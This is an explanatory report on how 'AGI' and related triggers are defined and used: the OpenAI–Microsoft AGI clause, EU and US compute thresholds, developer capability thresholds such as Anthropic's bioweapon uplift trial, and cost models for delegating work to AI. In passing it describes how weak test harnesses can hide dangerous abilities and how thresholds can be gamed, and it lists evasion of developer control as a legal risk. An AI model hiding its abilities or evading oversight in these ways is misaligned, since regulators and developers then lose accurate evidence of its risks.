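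Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building specialists, especially for high-stakes work such as medicine, instead of expecting one system to handle both protein folding and laundry. They base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern worth learning, while real tasks often have a lot in common. Someone who learns to read, for example, can use that skill in both law and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, though unrelated tasks may interfere with each other.

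The theorem can't show whether a specialized system is better for a particular job, so a buyer has to find out by testing. When researchers compared language models with planning programs, which did better depended on the kind of problem.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds adaptive intelligence as a stage between narrow and general AI, and keeps AGI as a possible later goal. It argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature while the abilities it would depend on are still undeveloped. This may be sensible advice for researchers, but adding a stage creates two boundaries to define instead of one.

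### Could enough narrow skills add up?

If human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills, a machine with a large enough collection might be general too. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) calls such a system an "archipelago of experts". He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few ideas in many areas. Their example is the inverse square law, one mathematical pattern that describes both gravity and electric forces. They contrast this with a huge collection of different calculators.

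Kilov replies that people seldom meet this standard. In a classic study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and attacking along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without damaging healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only three of 15 participants found this answer without a hint. In another, the researchers told participants to use the story, and all of them found it.

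Experts can be inflexible even within their own fields. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law. Kilov concludes that if we call these people intelligent, we should be willing to call a machine with millions of specialised modules intelligent too. No single module would make the collection general, so AGI could arrive gradually, with no decisive step for anyone to notice.

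This is a good answer to anyone who demands that machines reason more elegantly than people do. But participants in the tumour experiment had all the knowledge they needed and didn't recognise that it was relevant. A collection of skills might similarly fail without some way to identify which expert a problem requires. A fixed collection of modules also stays out of date until someone updates it, whereas an accountant can eventually learn the new tax law.

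Small gaps in coverage matter more in long jobs. If the modules cover 99% of the kinds of steps that arise at work, and a job needs 50 kinds chosen independently, the chance that the modules cover the whole job is only about 60%.

### Abilities that don't fit on one scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others, with "no sharp break" between the two. It rejects the common picture of AI progress as a line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and calls it more general when it works for a wider range of goals and environments. It argues that any single score would be arbitrary because there are so many goals and environments, and so many reasonable ways to weigh them.

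This problem is hard to avoid when systems have jagged profiles. One system is clearly ahead of another if it is better at everything, but that becomes less likely as we compare more abilities. If a coin toss decided which of two systems was better at each of ten abilities, the chance of either one winning all ten would be one in 512. In every other case, people who care about different abilities could reasonably rank the systems differently, or call them equal.

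Using more categories helps only partly. *Defining AI Agents* describes how Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised Google DeepMind's levels of AGI for offering only two options, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Their scale can distinguish a chess program from a system that works in several fields. But a system good at mathematics, law and programming could get the same grade as one good at driving, cooking and nursing, even though neither could do the other's work.

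Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its mistakes don't follow the patterns we know from people. For example, changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition program give an absurd answer. Critics took this as proof that such programs don't understand what they classify, but later experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people can't see. Humans have their own odd failures, such as optical illusions, and we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. A car that misreads a stop sign is equally dangerous whichever explanation is correct.

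Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that waiting for a humanlike system could be a serious mistake if AI can become superhuman without first becoming humanlike. A model could become better than any human at designing weapons while still being unable to count objects in a picture, and a government waiting for "human-level AI" would have no reason to act.

But they go a little too far in rejecting a single scale. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so the distinction between narrow and general systems is still useful for extreme cases. A single number can also summarize several tests reasonably well if systems that do well on one usually do well on the others. It is a poor guide to abilities those tests don't measure, as the gap between some models' scores on ARC Prize's puzzles and its games showed.

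### Who benefits from the word

Hanna and Bender focus on why people want to draw the line, more than on where it is. They call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps companies attract investment and avoid accountability. In June 2025 they argued that promises of AGI had helped to justify both Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure project, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives had passed. They suggest asking anyone who promotes or warns about AGI which social or political problems that person wants to cover up. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, similarly argues that both enthusiasts and people who warn of human extinction make AGI seem more credible.

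*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the use of names to win support back to the 1950s, when researchers coined "artificial intelligence" because they needed a label that would connect their varied projects and appeal to a funder. In a recent example, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he now preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. The new name didn't change what any model could do, but *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such language misdirects public concern and makes good regulation harder.

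But people who profit from a claim can still be right. A company that sells smoke alarms has an incentive to exaggerate the risk of fire, even though the risk is real. The company's motive is a reason to demand independent evidence, but it can't replace that evidence.

Bender also makes the factual claim that the technologies people call AI are separate systems built for separate purposes. This is true of protein-folding and Go programs, but a single language model can translate a letter, write software and explain a tax form. She distinguishes three meanings of generalisation: a system works on new data, an algorithm can learn different tasks in separate training runs, or a machine learns as flexibly as a person. None quite describes a language model, which does many tasks after a single course of training but doesn't learn as people do. The lack of a category for such systems has made the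 old distinction between narrow and general AI hard to apply.

### A theorem-prover that can't untangle ropes

The table applies each view to a hypothetical model that writes proofs and software as well as leading experts but can't work out how to untangle a few ropes in a picture, which most children could do. GPT-6 Astra comes close to this. It formalised the Navier–Stokes proof but untangled the ropes in only about a fifth of its attempts at MindTopo's visual puzzles. Some of the advice in the table comes directly from the researchers, and the rest follows from their reasoning.

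| View | Is the model general? | What should a buyer do? | What should a regulator do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is vague but real | It is a borderline case | Ask about the abilities the job needs | Name a specific milestone instead of AGI |
| AGI is not a milestone | The answer has no practical importance | Run careful trials before automating important work | Watch how people use it, and look for signs of self-improvement |
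| Adaptability matters more | No, and neither are people | Use specialists for high-stakes work | Measure how quickly it learns new tasks |
| Enough narrow skills add up | Possibly, despite the missing skill | Add a tool that can untangle ropes | Assess the model together with its tools |
| There is no single scale | In some respects, but not in others | Test each ability separately | Don't wait for a humanlike system |
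| The term serves its sellers | The question is a distraction | Demand evidence about the actual product | Ask who benefits from the claim |

People who believe the line is vague can still disagree about which side the model falls on. Todd would probably say the model isn't AGI, because he describes current AI as superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others. Chen and colleagues require only "almost all" tasks, so failing at one unusual task wouldn't rule it out. This disagreement doesn't matter to a software company that never needs to untangle ropes, or to a cable manufacturer that does.

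All these views allow for testing a product on the work it will do, so most of their advice to buyers is compatible. They differ more on how to interpret the failure. If intelligence lay on a single scale, failing a child's puzzle would be a reason to doubt the model's proofs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject that inference, and a checked proof is correct even if the model fails the puzzle. But the failure is still a warning about tasks nobody has tested. If a model fails one in 20 simple tasks chosen at random from those a company needs, the company should expect it to fail roughly one in 20 of the remaining simple tasks.

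The advice on what to buy also differs. A hospital that followed Goldfeder and colleagues would look for a separate specialist system for each critical task, while one that followed Kilov would have no reason to prefer separate products to one large package. The package may be cheaper to maintain, but the hospital would have to check that the package sends each case to the right module.

A larger disagreement is about how much time regulators have. Hanna and Bender would direct attention to existing social problems and to the companies' claims. Kapoor and Narayanan expect adoption to take decades, which would give regulators time to learn from early uses, but they also want warning of self-improvement. Toner recommends that people name the change they expect and explain what would cause it. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no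 longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. Regulators would need different evidence for each. To learn whether a laboratory has automated its research, they need information from inside it, while evidence about adaptability could come from employers who give the same system unfamiliar work.

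## What do contracts, laws and safety frameworks use as their trigger?

Contracts and laws often need a trigger, a condition that starts or ends somebody's duties. From 2019 to 2026, a commercial agreement worth billions of dollars used the arrival of AGI as a trigger. Legislators who wrote AI rules in the same years mostly chose measurable quantities, such as the computation used to train a model. AI developers based their safety frameworks on particular dangerous abilities.

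### The contract that depended on AGI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for access to its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which offered to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, exclusive rights would revert to OpenAI once it achieved AGI. This was probably an easy concession when AGI seemed remote. The public definition, in OpenAI's charter, was AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and it gave neither company a way to tell when AGI had been achieved.

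The companies later added a profit threshold, according to a December 2024 report in The Information. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the wording about valuable work, and notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

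The *ability* to generate a profit has to be forecast, so it seems harder to check than a profit figure, and the two companies could easily have made different forecasts. Profit also depends on the market as well as the model. A laboratory with a far better model and ten competitors might never earn the $100 billion that one with a modest model and no competitors could.

By mid-2025 the clause had become a bargaining tool. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had considered invoking it because of an AI coding agent. It also describes a dispute inside OpenAI over a research paper that sorted AI progress into five levels. Sources said the paper's specific claims could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. If they were right, the contract gave OpenAI a reason to avoid defining AGI.

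In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that some of Microsoft's rights would now last until a fixed date whatever the panel decided (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI (2026) published terms that no longer mentioned AGI.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
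| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended |

The April announcement describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. Less than five months later, OpenAI's president welcomed the public to the "AGI era". His statement had no effect on what OpenAI owed under the new terms, although a formal declaration of AGI under the old ones could have started a process worth billions of dollars.

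### Why the trigger was hard to use

An expert panel takes the verdict away from the company that wants it, but the experts still need a definition or a test, and OpenAI's announcement of the panel specified neither. Well-informed people had already disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4.5 met the charter's definition. A panel could have split in the same way, and its verdict might have depended mostly on who sat on it.

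Both companies also had a financial stake in whether AGI had been reached. Reuters reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and that these payments would essentially end with AGI. For every $10 billion OpenAI earned after that, it would have kept about $2 billion that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier dismissed claims to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Both men may have been sincere, but each took the position that favored his own company.

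The all-or-nothing ruling made this worse. If the 20% share had instead fallen by two percentage points at each of ten agreed milestones, a disagreement about one milestone would have affected a tenth of the money, and neither side would have had much reason to go to court.

Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay outside investors to take on part of the risk of a hurricane or flood. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Newer bonds often base payouts on a simple measure, such as the wind speed at a named place. This makes it clearer when a payout is due, but a slow, wet storm can destroy a town without triggering one.

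Reuters also mentions takeovers of drug companies in which the buyer pays more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. That trigger also depends on experts' judgment, so relying on experts was not what made the AGI clause unworkable. The FDA, however, has an established procedure and exists independently of the companies' contract.

OpenAI seems to have decided against deals that end when AGI is reached even before it dropped its existing AGI clause. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in the company, but $35 billion of that was conditional. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* lists a stock-market listing and a milestone redacted in the public filing, with a final deadline at the end of 2028. Some journalists guessed that the redacted milestone was AGI. Altman said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when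 AGI gets reached". That rules out AGI ending the partnership but, strictly speaking, AGI could still be a condition for Amazon's payment.

Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by August without OpenAI going public, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment, sending the final $35B* (2026), and Amazon's filing did not identify the milestones that released the money. The contract also let Amazon invest early, so the payment doesn't prove that OpenAI had reached any particular technical goal.

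### What counts as "general-purpose" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses the category of "general-purpose" models instead of AGI. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into other companies' products. The definition is based on breadth, though the word "competently" adds a modest requirement of depth, and it doesn't compare models with humans.

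A company still needs to know whether its own model qualifies as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an "indicative criterion": a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a written description. The guidelines don't list the tasks a model must be able to do, because general-purpose models vary too much for such a list to be workable.

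The figure roughly corresponds to a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens of text. The Commission likes this measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

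Its examples show how the criterion and the definition fit together. Imagine three models, each with 10²⁴ operations of training, ten times the indicative figure:

- An ordinary language model that learned from a broad range of text is likely to be general-purpose.
- A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion, because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose, because it does only one kind of task.
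- A chess model doesn't meet the criterion, because it produces no language or pictures, and its narrowness confirms the result.

The calculation is therefore only a first guess, and doubtful cases depend on the model's breadth. A model below 10²³ can also qualify if it is unusually general. Any definition based on "a wide range" leaves some room for argument, but this one spares most small developers from it. The old distinction between narrow and general AI still works here because the law needs to separate language models from chess programs, not from AGI.

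Providers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties. They must document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

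### A higher threshold for systemic risk

The stricter European duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose providers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross that threshold if trained on the same 17 trillion tokens.

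The presumption works in steps:

1. A provider that passes 10²⁵ operations, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. It may argue that its model nevertheless lacks the abilities of the most advanced models.
3. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop. If not, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

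The Commission has to look at more than compute when it designates a model. The criteria in an annex to the law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This trigger measures use, so a mediocre model could meet it if it were cheap and popular.

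Under a comparison with "the most advanced models", a model could fall outside the class as others improve, even if its own abilities stay the same. Suppose a model can help a criminal attack a hospital's computers. It may be among the most advanced when it is released, but two years later a model with the same abilities may be far behind the leaders. Its provider could then argue that it no longer belongs in the class, although the hospital would be no safer unless its defences had improved.

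The threshold is also getting old. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) of the news service MLex called it an outdated number from 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The law requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, but the Commission had not committed to an update. The text in force at the end of July still had 10²⁵.

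A fixed compute threshold can become too low and too high at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models pass it. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability. If that amount halved every year, a model that needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ in two years, and after that developers could build its equal without triggering the presumption.

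Performance can also improve after training. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly perfect without further training. The AI Act gives different duties to providers of "models" and of "systems", but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found that most definitions leave the boundary unclear. It proposes defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus an interface and any other components. Under those definitions, Astra's harness belongs to the system, so a threshold for training the model would not cover it.

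### Who checks the numbers?

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan, 2026).

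The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for the rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In an open letter to EU leaders that month, the signatories complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

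Only someone with access to the developer's records can easily check how much compute a training run used. Outsiders can estimate it from the size of the data centre and the length of the run, but they would struggle to catch a developer that slightly exceeded 10²⁵ operations and didn't report it.

### California and New York add company size

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both laws count later training and fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one long training run into stages. The heaviest duties in each law apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

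New York originally based that second threshold on spending. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version covered developers who had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

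Revenue is easier to verify than spending on computation, because large companies already have audited accounts. Both states also count the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't get under the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors and trained one of the world's most capable models, but had only $100 million in revenue, would count as a frontier developer but not a large one, whereas New York's original test would have put it in the stricter class.

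Another gap in the amended law concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Distillation can transfer much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. New York's first version explicitly covered distilled models, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version leaves them out.

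California and New York both define "catastrophic risk" by what a model might do in a single incident, not by compute: give expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An incident can also trigger a reporting deadline. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there may be an imminent risk of death. New York gives them 72 hours.

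### Federal access before release

The federal government's trigger is much harder to identify. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

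In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what brings a model under it or what a model must do to pass. As with the AGI clause, the people affected can't predict the verdict. Unlike the clause, the framework lets officials act on a danger that no legislator foresaw, without waiting for a parliament to change a numerical threshold.

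### Capability thresholds: one worked case

A capability threshold is a stated level of a specific ability at which a developer must put certain safeguards in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework built on such thresholds. Help with making biological weapons is the best example, because all three frameworks cover it and Anthropic has described a complete case, including the ability, the test for it and the safeguard.

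Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such a weapon and use it. In May 2025 the company tested Claude Opus 4 for this ability in several ways. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. According to Anthropic's report on the model, the internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with the model scored 63%, about two and a half times as high.

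Building a working weapon takes much more than a good written plan. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. Under its policy, that uncertainty was enough to trigger stronger safeguards. The company released the model with programs that watch conversations for dangerous biological content and block it, and with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

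The cleverest part of this design is where it puts the burden of proof. The safeguard applied when there was doubt, so nobody had to settle exactly how much the model could help. Under the AGI clause, by contrast, nothing changed until someone established that AGI had arrived.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and requires safeguards before these models are released. At the "Critical" level above it, safeguards are also required during development. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one.

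Unlike declarations of AGI, these thresholds have already affected releases. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was delayed because of its hacking abilities.

Under safety frameworks, the developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. A careless test can make a model look safe because a poor harness can hide a dangerous ability. For example, a poor harness hid much of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers can also rewrite their own frameworks. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

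State laws now give these documents some legal force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that large frontier developers must establish and publish safety protocols. Compute and revenue determine which companies need a protocol under the New York law, but the companies write much of the protocol themselves.

### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | How easily can outsiders check it? | How could someone game it? | What does it miss? |
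|---|---|---|---|
| AGI verdict | Hardly at all without an agreed test | Choose a convenient definition, or time the declaration | Dangerous abilities in systems that aren't AGI |
| Training compute | Fairly easily, with the developer's records | Distil a larger model, or stop just below the line | Better training methods, tools and harnesses |
| Capability | With difficulty, since it takes experts and access to the model | Test with a weak harness | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
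| Use | Easily, from customer records | Sell through intermediaries | Use inside the laboratory, or by a few dangerous customers |
| Date | By looking at a calendar | Release a product just before the deadline | Progress that is faster or slower than expected |

Companies can time their launches to take advantage of even a date-based trigger. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a company could gain two years by launching a few weeks early. A date still suits a commercial licence, because no expert panel is needed to confirm that 2032 has arrived. The two companies accept that the licence may end at an inconvenient time, and they can price that risk in advance.

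The danger of a model helping someone make biological weapons depends on what the model can do, so capability is the closest match for a trigger and a date would be a poor one. Testing every model thoroughly would be expensive, but a compute threshold can reduce the number of tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that the threshold picks out nine of them along with 20 harmless models. Regulators could then test 29 models instead of 100 and miss one dangerous model. Europe has the power to designate a model below the threshold for such cases, but only if somebody notices it.

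As distillation and better methods spread, more of the dangerous models will fall below any fixed threshold. If the threshold picked out only five of the ten dangerous models, the other five would go untested, and the same 20 harmless models would still need testing. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also mean testing many more harmless ones from small developers.

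Knowing whether a system is AGI would help little at either stage. That is harder to establish than the amount of compute, so it can't serve as an easy first check. It is also less specific than the result of a capability test, so a developer couldn't use it to decide whether to guard against weapons, hacking or something else.

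## When should an organisation trust a system with a given task?

An organisation deciding whether to use an AI system for a task can compare the different ways of doing the work by their expected cost per case, as long as that cost includes the mistakes that nobody catches.

### The cost of a case

Suppose an insurer wants a model to process claims, and an employee to check each result before the insurer pays. The expected cost is

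cost per case = model cost + review cost + error rate × share of errors missed × loss per error

In this invented example, the model costs $1 per claim and the check costs $4. The model gets 4% of claims wrong, reviewers catch 75% of its errors, and each error they miss costs $500. An employee working without the model costs $15 per claim and gets 1% wrong.

| Way of working | Cost of the work | Expected loss from errors | Total |
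|---|---|---|---|
| Model with review | $1 + $4 | 4% × 25% × $500 = $5 | $10 |
| Employee alone | $15 | 1% × $500 = $5 | $20 |
| Model without review | $1 | 4% × $500 = $20 | $21 |

With review, the model lets through one error in every 100 claims. The employee has the same error rate, so the reviewed model is $10 cheaper however much an error costs. The $4 check is worthwhile because it prevents $15 of losses. If an error cost only $100, the check would prevent $3 of losses and the insurer should stop it.

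This calculation doesn't depend on whether the system is called AGI. A system could meet OpenAI's charter definition and still be bad at this insurer's claims, or be good enough at them without meeting any definition. The insurer has to measure the error rate on its own claims, because benchmarks of paid work mostly contain tasks other than its own. If a claim takes many steps, the insurer has to measure the error rate for the finished claim, since small errors compound.

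The formula leaves out the cost of redoing rejected claims, but at $15 each this adds only 45 cents per case. Leaving out harm to other people is more serious. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the customer doesn't complain, the insurer loses nothing, but the customer may lose thousands of dollars. The formula counts that loss only if whoever sets the loss per error includes it.

### When generality matters

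A system's generality becomes important when an organisation has no error rate for the cases it wants to hand over. Suppose the insurer has tested its model only on car claims and now receives claims from farms. If the model's performance carries over, a farm claim also costs $10 with review. If it doesn't carry over and the error rate is 40%, the cost is $55. An employee would still cost $20. If p is the chance that the performance carries over, then

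expected cost of using the model = $10 × p + $55 × (1 − p)

This is less than $20 when p is above 78%. Evidence that a model handles many kinds of unfamiliar work well is a reason to think p is higher, and so to use the model on untested cases.

The insurer could also run a test first. The value of information is how much learning a fact before deciding improves the expected outcome. If p is 80%, using the model straight away costs $19 per claim on average. If the insurer first found out whether the performance carried over, it would use the model when it did and employees when it didn't, at an average cost of 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $20 = $12. The information is therefore worth $7 per claim.

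| Chance that performance carries over | Best choice without a test | Expected cost | Expected cost if the insurer knew | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Employee | $20.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| 80% | Model | $19.00 | $12.00 | $7.00 |
| 99% | Model | $10.45 | $10.10 | $0.35 |

For 10,000 farm claims at 80%, knowing whether the performance carries over is worth $70,000. A trial in which the model and an employee process the same 100 claims would cost about $1,600. The insurer could expect about four errors if the performance carries over and about 40 if it doesn't, so the result would probably be clear. With only 100 farm claims in total, the information would be worth at most $700, so only a much smaller trial would make sense.

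The same reasoning shows when it is useful to know whether a model is AGI. Suppose the insurer thinks p is 90%, and would raise it to 95% on learning that the model is AGI or lower it to 85% on learning that it isn't. It would use the model in both cases, so the answer wouldn't affect its decision. The answer would be useful if it could move p across the 78% threshold, but trying the model on a few dozen farm claims would usually be more informative.

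Employers routinely make this kind of inference about people. Someone who handles complicated car claims well can probably learn to read a farm policy, because human abilities tend to be correlated. The inference is weaker for a system with a jagged profile of abilities. GPT-6 Astra could formalise a famous proof but usually failed to untangle a few ropes, so its success at a difficult task is weaker evidence that it can do an apparently easier one than the same success would be for a person. A manager who estimates a model's p as they would a job applicant's will probably set it too high.

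A system with a good average can also do badly on some kinds of cases. The insurer's 4% error rate might combine a 2% rate on ordinary claims, which are 95% of the total, with a 42% rate on claims with foreign documents. If a new contract raises the share of claims with foreign documents from 5% to 25%, the overall error rate rises to 12%, and the same model now costs $20 per claim, as much as an employee. If the insurer had measured the two groups separately, it could have sent claims with foreign documents to employees from the start, which would have cut the original average cost from $10 to about $8 per claim.

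### How many clean cases are enough?

A record without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a system errs in a fraction e of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find how large e could plausibly be, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for e:

1. (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n

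After 100 cases with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a run that long without errors would happen less than 5% of the time. With one error in 100 cases, the bound rises to about 4.7%, and with five it rises to about 10%.

The rule and the cost formula together show when an organisation can afford to stop checking. Review saves money as long as the error rate × the share of errors caught × the loss per error exceeds the cost of the review. The table keeps the insurer's $4 check and 75% catch rate but varies the loss per error.

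| Loss per error | Error rate below which review stops paying | Clean cases needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.07% | About 280 |
| $5,000 | 0.107% | About 2,800 |
| $50,000 | 0.0107% | About 28,000 |

A model with a 4% error rate would have about one chance in 90,000 of processing 280 claims without an error, so the test would almost certainly expose it. Most organisations should expect never to collect enough cases to stop checking for the most expensive errors. A less cautious insurer might stop checking sooner, because the true error rate is probably some way below the bound.

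### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is using staged delegation, in which a system gains independence as its record grows. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is open to adults, covers only creams and other topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, using photographs and structured medical information.

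ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in steps. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, up to about the 500th patient. After that, physicians review only a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician. ABC News reports a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly sampling. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

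Clean records would support upper bounds of about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. But a record without disagreements is unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases, and at exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. The bounds are therefore more relevant to serious errors. In the early stage, when physicians approve every prescription in advance, they can stop a dangerous one before it causes an adverse event. The state would therefore learn more from counting the serious errors they stopped than from counting adverse events.

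With 100 patients, the 95% requirement is a reasonable filter. If it allows up to five disagreements, a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time.

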